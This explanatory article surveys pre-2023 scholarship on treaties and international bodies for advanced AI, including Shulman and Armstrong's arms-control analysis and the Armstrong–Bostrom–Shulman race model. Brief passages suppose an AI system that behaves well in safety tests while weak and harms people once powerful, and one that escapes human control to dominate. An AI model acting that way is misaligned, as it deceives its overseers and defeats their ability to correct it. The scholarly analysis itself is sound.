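# International institutions and treaties for advanced AI: the scholarship before 2023 and what became of it

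## The problem and the precedents scholars borrowed

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the agreements and organisations through which states manage AI together, and the research on what those should look like. Part of that research concerns advanced AI, meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems, including hypothetical ones that surpass human ability. From 2009 to 2022, a small group of philosophers, lawyers, historians and security analysts asked how states might jointly control or develop such systems, or share the wealth they create. No international body for advanced AI existed, so they studied the institutions and treaties that states had already created for nuclear energy, particle physics, climate science and weapons, and asked how much would carry over to AI.

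### Why one country's rules may not be enough

When a factory pollutes a river that flows into the next country, the government that could stop the pollution has little reason to, because its own citizens do not drink the water. Economists call this kind of harm, which falls on people other than those who cause it, a negative externality.

AI can produce the same pattern. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, pointed to systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals or search code for weaknesses. Someone in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a third, so a state with strict rules remains exposed to what laxer states allow. The number of states whose rules matter may also grow. The paper cites estimates that the cost of the compute (processing power)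 needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years, within reach of many more governments and companies.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, had made the argument about much larger harms five years earlier, in *AI Governance* (2018). He listed four: dictatorships that AI surveillance makes nearly impossible to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and competition so fierce that everyone gives up what they care about to keep up. He described these as externalities that "spill across borders and generations". They were conjectures about future systems, and Dafoe said that his focus on extreme risks did not mean he thought them likely.

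Competition makes the problem harder. Suppose two companies in rival countries are each close to a powerful new system, and whichever finishes first will take most of the profit or the military advantage. Thorough safety testing would take either of them six months. If both test, neither loses ground and both end up with safer systems. But if only one tests, it will finish second. As long as losing looks worse than the risk of an accident, each has a reason to skip the tests whatever the other does, so both take more risk than either wanted.

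A national law can stop this among domestic companies, but it cannot bind companies abroad, so its opponents can argue that it merely hands the lead to a rival. Ho and colleagues observe that people were already using this argument against AI regulation in 2023. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had turned the reasoning into a formal model in 2013. Some of that reasoning remains unsettled. Dafoe thought it plausible that a race grows more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he posed this as a research question. He also cited Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race can itself do harm.

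The gains from AI may also be concentrated in a few places. Dafoe explained that an AI service costs a great deal to develop but very little to supply to each additional customer, and that each new customer brings data that improves the service and attracts more customers. A few firms could end up with most of the value, leaving countries without such firms to tax profits that can move elsewhere. Even free access would not fully solve this because, as Ho and colleagues note, people without internet service, computing power or technical training cannot make much use of an AI system. Clashing national rules could widen the gap if developers decline to sell in countries whose laws they distrust.

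None of this proves that states need a new institution. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes alternatives. A government with a large market can regulate at home and rely on foreign firms to adapt, which lawyers call the "Brussels Effect" when the European Union does it. Many international lawyers argue that existing human rights law, the law of war and the rules on state responsibility already apply to AI. Both arguments are strong for ordinary commercial harms but seem weaker for a race, because a secret military programme doesn't depend on European customers and general legal principles don't provide for inspections.

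It was also unclear whether states would cooperate even if they saw the need. Dafoe listed conditions that favour agreement and judged that AI did poorly on four of them. It was unclear what compliance would consist of, outsiders could not easily check it, a state that kept its word could suffer badly if another cheated, and the temptation to cheat was strong. He saw some hope because governments might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to everyone's survival, and because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative. The second reason has since weakened. By 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment to China.

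### Treaties, organisations and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. It does not bind states that stay out, so who joins matters as much as what the text says. An international organisation is a standing body that states set up, usually by treaty, with its own staff and powers. One example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose officials can interpret unclear rules, examine complaints and help with further negotiations. Some treaties create no organisation and work only because each party expects the others to respond in kind if it breaks the agreement.

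Soft law consists of principles or standards that states agree on without being legally bound by them, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Soft law can still influence behaviour because governments copy it into national law and criticise one another for ignoring it.

In Dafoe's account, these forms of cooperation often follow one another, from shared norms to weak treaties between a few states and then to institutions. He saw a trade-off at each step, since more detailed rules can work better but need more agreement to get started. The WTO grew out of a looser trade agreement, the GATT. The legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith suggested the same gradual path for an AI organisation.

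### Four jobs and four precedents

*International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Ho and colleagues instead divide the work into eight functions. Both schemes reduce to four jobs: finding facts, setting rules, checking and enforcing, and building or sharing something together.

| Job | Models in *International AI Institutions* | Functions in Ho and colleagues |
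|---|---|---|
| Find facts | Scientific consensus-building | Build consensus on opportunities and risks |
| Set rules | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy | Set safety norms and standards; support their implementation |
| Check and enforce | Enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response | Monitor compliance; control inputs such as compute |
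| Build or share together | International joint research; distribution of benefits or access | Support safety research; develop frontier AI; distribute access to it |

Emergency response fits awkwardly with checking, and belongs there mainly because a body can respond to a dangerous system only if it learns about the system in time.

Most writers explained what they wanted by naming an institution that already did it, and four names come up again and again.

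The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a precedent for a fact-finding institution. It assesses climate research for the world's governments and leaves policy decisions to them. Its motto is "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

Arms-control treaties are agreements in which states, often rivals, limit the kinds, numbers or uses of their weapons. They are a precedent for setting rules between parties that do not trust each other and for checking compliance. Dafoe's example of a success was the diplomacy that led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

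States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Its inspectors verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" nearly always have these inspections in mind, although the agency also writes safety standards and promotes peaceful nuclear technology.

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory that its member states fund and run together. Scholars cited it as a precedent when they wanted governments to pool money, computers and scientists in one place.

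The Baruch Plan, a failed US proposal from 1946, had nearly as much influence as these working institutions. It would have given an international Atomic Development Authority control of dangerous nuclear activities. The same body would have policed the technology and developed it, two jobs that the IAEA and CERN keep separate.

The plan is at the strongest end of a scale that Dafoe drew for outside bodies that might prevent an AI race. The weakest agency would only write safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means. A stronger agency, which he compared to the IAEA and the WTO, would also rule on violations and authorise states to punish them. A still stronger one could enforce its own rulings. The strongest, like the Atomic Development Authority, would hold the dangerous technology itself so that the great powers did not. Dafoe considered the standards agency feasible and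 almost certainly worth pursuing. He asked what could persuade great powers to give up as much control as the stronger versions require, but offered no answer.

*International AI Institutions* warns that analogies to bodies such as the IAEA and CERN, which states founded in the 1950s, can hide how much international politics has changed since then. Governments now extend existing bodies more often than they create new ones, and the United States increasingly uses non-binding agreements instead of treaties. The review also finds that most proposals are vague and do not specify the features an institution would need in order to work. A famous name makes this easy to miss. The phrase "a CERN for AI", for example, leaves open who would pay, who could join and who could use the results.

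### Who wrote, and from where

The earliest work came from outside universities. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit founded in 2000, spent its first years trying to persuade people that machines more intelligent than humans could be dangerous. Carl Shulman's 2009 paper on arms control came out of this circle. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which it said was to avoid confusion with Singularity University (MIRI 2013). It moved its main effort to technical research the same year, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

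Oxford then became the centre of the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects, and it published both the 2013 race model and Dafoe's agenda. Dafoe started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016, and a successor programme began at Oxford in 2017. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says he founded it in 2018 inside Bostrom's institute and that it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Its independence allowed it to survive the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, which by its own account shut on 16 April 2024 after years of conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew its staff's contracts.

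Cambridge had a sister institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees set it up in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our species.

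Legal scholars came to the subject separately and wrote draft mandates and voting rules rather than scenarios. Besides Erdélyi, they included Reinmar Nindler and Simon Chesterman, who each designed an agency modeled partly on the IAEA. Grant Wilson had proposed a treaty on emerging technologies before either of them, in 2013. Under his treaty, a panel of experts would decide whether a line of research gave reasonable grounds for concern, and if it did, states would have to regulate it or temporarily ban it.

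Policy researchers in Washington focused on AI and national security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published a report on AI and international security by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and colleagues in 2018. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch it.

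The field was tiny even at its busiest. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said that "almost a dozen of us" worked at the Oxford centre. Its GovAI annual report for 2018 counted just over ten pieces of research. There was hardly anything before 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute's own list of its key papers has nine under AI governance, and only the 2013 race model is older than 2017. (Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is listed separately, among the books.) In 2018 Dafoe wrote that scholarly attention to the AI revolution "remains negligible".

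These writers also knew one another. Dafoe's 2018 acknowledgements include Bostrom, Shulman and Tallinn, as well as Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal, who were later among Ho's co-authors. When several of these writers cite the same precedent, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than the same number of independent papers would be.

The main cases, by date:

- 2009: Carl Shulman considers arms control for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems design better AI systems.
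- 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman publish their model of an AI race.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* examines AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and what should govern it.
- 2017 to 2022: Scholars and analysts propose an inspection agency, a CERN for AI, a central AI organisation, confidence-building measures for military AI, and ways to verify agreements.
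- 2018: France and Canada plan an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, and Dafoe publishes his research agenda.
- 2020: Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose the Windfall Clause, a company's advance promise to give away a share of extremely large profits.
- 2021: Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons from the Baruch Plan.
- 2023: Ho and colleagues, among many others, publish designs for new international AI institutions.

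## Arms control for an intelligence explosion: Carl Shulman's 2009 paper and the race model

By 2009, some writers wanted regulation to slow AI research. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such regulation, and some of them cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman asked whether software and nuclear weapons are alike enough for that comparison to settle the question.

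Shulman started from a forecast by several earlier writers that some time this century people would write software at least as capable as a skilled human, either by designing it from scratch or by copying the workings of a human brain. The software would then design its own successors. If that happened fast enough, people would have no time to think about what the programs were doing, let alone supervise them. Regulation would give them some of that time, which researchers could use to check that the machines were safe and broadly beneficial. Shulman thought the sceptics' comparison with nuclear weapons needed checking, because a difference between software and bombs might make a treaty easier or harder to reach, or more worth having.

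Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong examined these differences in an extended abstract for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. They concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do.

### Higher stakes and harder inspections

Shulman and Armstrong worried about the speed of research after an intelligence explosion. If one government reaches that point six months before its rival, and AI systems do decades of research in those months, the rival will be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm it safely, even of its nuclear weapons. They did not think that AI weapons such as drones would upset the balance between great powers, because a country with worse drones can still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons.

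Gaps of that size are common. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but keeping it would have taken vast resources and many lives. Shulman and Armstrong thought that the winner of an AI race could make its monopoly permanent with far fewer resources and deaths. A state that doesn't trust its rivals with that much power, or wants it for itself, has a strong reason to hurry.

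Hurrying is more dangerous with AI because the danger comes during development, before anyone uses the technology against an enemy. The closest nuclear parallel is the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that a test might ignite the atmosphere. They judged this extremely improbable from informal calculations, and a formal study confirmed the result only after the tests. History therefore offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a *large* risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Armstrong thought advanced AI might force leaders to make that choice. A system might behave well in safety tests while it is weak and cause great harm once it is powerful. Giving AI systems more computing power would speed up research, but it would also make them too fast or too numerous for people to supervise in detail. Most of the benefits of coming first would go to the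 winner, but an accident would threaten everyone, so the states least worried about the risk would tend to pull ahead.

This gives states a stronger reason to agree than they had with nuclear weapons, since one more nuclear power does not by itself endanger everybody. Shulman and Armstrong still thought a ban on AI unlikely, because AI has too many peaceful uses for governments to give up without strong evidence of a near-term danger. They saw more promise in an agreement to develop AI slowly, with strict safety measures, and to share the benefits among all the powers.

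Cheating is the main obstacle to AI arms control. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment. AI research, according to the paper, needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout every member state. Cheating would also be hard to punish. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that secretly builds a bomb, but a country that secretly sets off an intelligence explosion may soon be strong enough to ignore them. Inspectors would therefore have to catch the cheating before it succeeds, a much higher standard than nuclear inspectors usually face.

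Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone and take the later steps slowly. But this assumes that somebody has already won the dangerous part of the race. It also relies on the kind of national monopoly that they warned in the same abstract could end in permanent totalitarianism.

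### McGinnis's case against a treaty

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, had meanwhile reached the opposite policy conclusion from similar facts. His *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis 2010) answered Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up the technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis thought such a ban was hopeless. States had failed to talk Iran and North Korea out of their nuclear ambitions, and nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because there are relatively few ways to build one and each takes large facilities. There are many routes to advanced AI, with more still to discover, and research "can be done in a garage". He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. If the United States gave up AI alone, it would only increase the incentive for hostile states to develop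 it.

He also dismissed Joy's suggestion that scientists take a kind of Hippocratic oath. He argued that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears, that governments would not let their scientists keep such an oath, and that private industry would pay people to break it. Even a scientist who meant to keep it, he added, could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

McGinnis wanted the US government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people. He argued that people fear AI because they imagine it with human motives. Evolution gave animals a drive to put themselves first, but AI will not be a direct product of evolution, so the more likely problem is a machine indifferent to human welfare. He thought programmers could fix this by building human values into the system's decisions. But he conceded that a system bred through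 competition between rival versions might turn out malevolent, and that a will to power might emerge unplanned.

The funding would work like medical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing projects that advance AI and include safeguards. McGinnis preferred grants to a prize because nobody could define friendly AI well enough to say who had won. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. If friendly systems kept a head start in computing power, they could help defend against dangerous ones.

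Shulman and Armstrong did not cite McGinnis, but they disagree with his assumption that a well-funded safe project could stay ahead. They argued that a race puts whoever spends time on safety at a disadvantage, and that grants do not change this unless they also produce a large lead. McGinnis would answer that their alternative needs inspections no state would accept. They admitted that the inspections would be extraordinarily intrusive, so the main disagreement is over how dangerous an unrestricted race would be. If the danger is modest, as McGinnis thought, the inspections are not worth the intrusion.

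His remark about garages no longer holds up well for the most capable systems, because computing on the scale that Ho and colleagues described is much easier to detect than a clever programmer. But the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, so a treaty could cover the newest systems fairly well and still lose control over systems at older levels of ability. That would be a problem if systems at those levels were dangerous enough.

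### Tomasik on cooperation, and on whether to discuss it

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the nonprofit Foundational Research Institute, quoted McGinnis's argument and partly accepted it. He thought that governments would probably take over AI development once they understood its military importance, and that hostility between them would encourage carelessness. He cited the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms-control agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a technological change it wanted and was able to make.

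Tomasik nevertheless thought cooperation was worth pursuing. He suggested that better verification, stronger international institutions, trade and weaker nationalism might help. He pointed out that there would be no reason to race if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. His best hope in the long run was a world government with a monopoly on military development, which would remove the competitors altogether. He did not want to depend on that, and said that people should also prepare arms control that works between today's states. He cited biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as evidence that bans can succeed. These precedents are weaker than they look, because none of these weapons could have given its owner a lead like the one Shulman and Armstrong described.

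A friend had raised a different objection with Tomasik: public talk of an AI arms race might start one. The philosopher David Chalmers had found some support for this when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent an intelligence explosion, because that would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Tomasik decided that the risk of talking was small because super-powerful AI already appeared in popular films. He also argued that governments cannot design verification for a technology they have not thought about. Governments that begin early, he argued, are more likely to see that they have time to negotiate, though he admitted that this was a gut feeling. He suspected that money spent directly on technical safety research would do more good than money spent on cooperation.

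### The race model

In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong promised a mathematical model of the race. They published it with Nick Bostrom two years later, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper describes several teams, which can be companies or countries, competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has four ingredients.

- **Ability.** Chance gives each team an ability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. All values in that range are equally likely.
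- **Safety.** Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore always slow a team down.
- **Disaster.** The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. A winner with safety 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster the other 30%.
- **Enmity.** Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

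Each team then settles on a safety level that it would gain nothing by changing, given what the others are doing. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues found the equilibrium for three cases, when no team knows any team's ability, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows every team's ability.

### Two teams that know each other's ability

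For two teams in the third situation whose abilities differ by d, Armstrong and colleagues state that the leader always wins and that its safety level is d/e, or 1 if d is larger than e. They explain why in one sentence and leave out the algebra, which is short. If the leader's safety is s, the follower starts d behind and must cut its own safety to just below s − d to overtake.

- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth s − d.
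- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e).
- Overtaking does not pay as long as s − d is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses s = d/e.

Suppose the lead is 0.2. At full enmity the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. At half enmity (e = 0.5) the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster falls to 60%. To overtake the leader at half enmity, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

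As Dafoe later suggested, a race in this model becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, because a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

When enmity is below 1, d/e is only the safest of several equilibria. Suppose that at half enmity the follower takes no precautions at all. The leader then cannot raise its safety above 0.2 without losing, and the follower cannot lower its own any further, so neither has a reason to move. The leader's safety stays at the same level as at full enmity. This outcome requires the follower to take risks it would regret if it won, which is a good reason to prefer the d/e equilibrium, but it is less clear that real teams would reach it.

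### Why more knowledge can be more dangerous

When two teams know neither their own ability nor each other's, a slight cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning only a little, because the cut matters only if the teams are almost level. The equilibrium safety is µ/2e, up to a maximum of 1. At µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

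If each team knows only its own ability, the weaker teams take more risk. With two teams at full enmity, each chooses a safety level of half its ability, so a team with an ability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. If the teams also know each other's abilities, the danger comes from close races, because both teams know that a small cut in safety decides who wins.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for two teams:

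| Maximum ability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A larger µ also reduces risk, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on the case. In the second row public knowledge is safer, because a team that can see it is well ahead can be careful, while a team that knows only that it is weak will gamble.

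Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. At µ = 1 and full enmity, going from two teams to five under complete ignorance raises it from 50% to 80%. The exception is when knowledge is private and µ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues drew practical advice from this. Funders could favour research in which cutting corners gains little. Teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They could also agree to be more careful than the equilibrium predicts, or merge, an idea that Bostrom and Daniel Dewey soon developed into proposals for a joint project. The model implies that teams should keep their abilities private where enmity or µ is high, but Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

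The model is about knowledge of each side's ability, so it is not necessarily an argument against arms-control inspections. An inspector could report only whether each side was taking the promised precautions, without revealing who was ahead. In practice, though, it might be hard to check the precautions without learning a good deal about the system.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and keeps it. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that a real laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe their current work could kill everyone. That weakens the claim that teams are better off not knowing their own progress, since a team that knows it is close to a dangerous system may slow down. Another commenter observed that the model would fit a race in bioengineering equally well. A third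 preferred "race" to "arms race" because only the first to arrive matters and being slightly ahead along the way brings no benefit. That is true of the model, but someone pointed out in reply that real companies profit from having the best AI at every stage.

The model also has no regulator and no sabotage. Omitting sabotage is a serious gap if the winner takes everything, because a state that expects to lose permanently has a reason to attack its rival's project before it is finished. The model assumes that teams share nothing. Bostrom later argued that rivals would not share what they learn about safety. Tomasik replied that they would not share what they learn about building AI either, which slows everyone down, so the overall effect of this secrecy is unclear.

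Later writers have questioned how much the winner would gain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists reasons why even a superintelligence might fail to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country can keep the systems that control its weapons disconnected from outside networks, and even a swarm of tiny drones sent to block its missile launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads working. If that is right, coming second is less terrible than Shulman and Armstrong supposed. In the model, e is then lower and the leader can take more precautions. But this only helps if governments believe it, since a government that expects to lose everything will race even if it is wrong.

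The source of the danger is also in dispute. Security specialists writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considered whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence. The race model cannot address the second possibility because it includes no events before somebody wins.

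Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that teams either have information or lack it, whereas real governments decide what to reveal. *When the world's at stake*, an article on the defence and security website War on the Rocks, considers a deal in which two states warn each other of major advances. Both might want this if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead would be decisive, the leader loses by giving warnings and has no reason to join. Monitoring is therefore hardest to arrange when a lead matters most, which is the situation that most worried Shulman and Armstrong.

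Dodge and Hochberg (2026) raise a sharper version of McGinnis's doubts about cheating, arguing that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will hold American companies to the rules. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. Their argument is strong against a treaty that relies on each state to police itself, but weaker against one with inspections, which exist because the parties expect each other to cheat.

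Recent history gives some support to both sides, since rivals have accepted inspections but can easily stop accepting them. According to Uppsala University (2026), states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The institute that Shulman belonged to in 2011, now called MIRI, has kept working on the problem. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on its research, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. The speaker concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. He lists possible penalties for states that break the treaty, from sanctions to the destruction of their infrastructure.

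## What good AI governance should achieve: Bostrom, Dewey and Dafoe, 2014 to 2020

The 2013 race model ends when one team wins, and leaves open what the winner should do with its success, who should benefit and who should decide. Bostrom and a few colleagues took up those questions over the next seven years, mostly before they asked which organisations states would need. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe called for research on humanity's highest interests, on how AI is likely to change relations between states, and on the most promising strategies. Starting with goals makes sense because a body meant to slow a race needs different members and powers from one meant to share wealth.

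### Bostrom's common good principle

In an early paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence's highest goal might be to serve humanity or to serve one particular person, with no wish to rebel in either case. Even a perfectly controlled AI could therefore be a disaster for everyone except its owner.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the common good principle: people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. He thought that researchers and companies could first adopt it as a voluntary moral commitment, and that governments could later write it into laws and treaties, once someone had turned it into specific requirements that outsiders could check.

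In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a version of the principle as the last of its *AI Principles*, adding that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". But two rival developers can both sincerely accept the principle and still race, each convinced that humanity will be better off if it wins. The principle would slow them only if each believed the other's promise to share. In the race model, that trust would lower enmity and let the leader take more precautions.

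Bostrom also argued in the book for international collaboration, because partners have less reason to hurry and so can spend more on safety. They are less likely to fight over a project that is close to success, can exchange ideas about how to control the system, and are more likely to spread the gains widely.

Bostrom thought a joint project would need far tighter security than a scientific collaboration such as CERN. Its researchers might have to live and work in isolation, with one carefully checked channel to the outside world. He doubted that anyone could achieve such security at the time, but thought better lie detection and surveillance might make it possible later in the century. The project could have a small staff as long as many people had a say in its aims. In principle, the UN General Assembly could sponsor a project that employed a single scientist.

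In slides for a January 2017 conference, Bostrom (2017) listed three suppositions under which he feared doom: (1) making an AI system safe might take significant extra work after it is built, (2) safe operation might at first make the system perform worse, or (3) the world after advanced AI might contain inventions that make it easy to devastate civilisation. The first two are most worrying when many groups have the same system at the same time, because whoever skips the extra work gets to use it first. Bostrom favoured openness for the time being, but thought the leading groups should prepare to coordinate their research later, or ideally to pool it, and to hold back discoveries when necessary.

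### Dewey's four ways to end the period of risk

Daniel Dewey, also at Oxford, was at first sceptical of grand plans. In his May 2014 slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion*, Dewey (2014) listed three kinds of future solution: safety engineering, regulation of AI research, and radical measures such as extreme surveillance. He judged that planning and carrying out a complete solution was "probably too hard", because people did not yet know enough. He preferred to help future decision-makers become better informed, coordinate better and know more about technical safety. His model was climate science, where researchers did valuable work long before anyone proposed solutions. He warned that the process could take tens or even hundreds of years.

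Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, worked out what a complete solution would have to do. He considered a world in which each AI project carries some risk of a catastrophic fast takeoff, a sudden jump to far greater ability. In that world, humanity's chance of survival shrinks exponentially as projects accumulate.

If each project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving n projects is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 projects and less than 1% after 500. Halving the risk of each project only doubles the number of projects it takes to reach the same chance of survival. Making projects safer can therefore delay a catastrophe, but something else has to end the period of risk.

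The argument is weaker if developers learn quickly. If the first project carries a 10% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them stays above 80%. Dewey had reason to doubt that risk would fall this way. He expected that many projects might be unable or unwilling to pay for robust control of their systems, so the careful ones could not bring the total risk down by themselves.

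He therefore wanted strategies that would still work if governments nationalised, regulated or restricted AI projects, and that allowed for the difficulty of controlling powerful AI as well as building it. He found four classes that could plausibly succeed:

- International coordination, in which governments agree to restrict dangerous projects or to run them together.
- A sovereign AI, which acts on its own judgement to prevent further danger.
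- An AI-empowered project, whose human members use AI to become powerful enough to stop dangerous projects elsewhere.
- Another decisive technological advantage, in which some other invention gives one group that power.

The last three depend on one actor becoming strong enough to stop everyone else. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how a state with a decisive advantage could turn a world without a central authority into a hierarchy that it controls, or how an AI that escaped human control could end up at the top instead. A sovereign AI would be put at the top on purpose, which would make any mistake in its goals very hard to undo.

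Coordination avoids this but requires more of governments. One version he considered was a joint international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, modelled on the Baruch Plan, though he thought it might be politically intractable. States would have to give up their own projects before they could know whether the joint one would work or treat them fairly.

### Twelve goals for people who disagree

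If states did build something together, they would need some agreement on its purpose. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) looked for goals that people with very different politics could share. They wrote the first version in 2016 and assumed, without arguing the point, that superintelligence might arrive this century.

Bostrom and colleagues asked whether superintelligence would give both people who already care a great deal about economic equality and people who hardly care about it a reason to care more. They did not try to decide which group is right. In their notation, a function f_Y turns X, the emphasis someone puts on equality today, into the emphasis that person should put on it in new circumstances Y. They called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow at every point. Here the points are political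 positions and the arrows show which way each should move. The method is useful only if the arrows follow a pattern, since otherwise each ideology needs its own analysis.

They found twelve such goals, which they called desiderata:

| Group | Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and caution in using it |
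| Efficiency | Conditional stabilisation | Drastic measures in time, if nothing less would prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems that stay stable and adapt |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Support for widely accepted causes once they cost a tiny fraction of all resources |
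| Allocation | Continuity | No needlessly large concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Little or no mistreatment of digital minds that can feel |
| Population | Population policy | Coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers who can cope with an unfamiliar situation |
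| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Fast decisions that take effect worldwide, or slower AI development |
| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms that can change with circumstances |

The population goals arise because software is easy to copy. If a society gave votes to digital minds, one of them could make a million copies of itself before an election. Bostrom and colleagues thought the society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever could afford the most copies.

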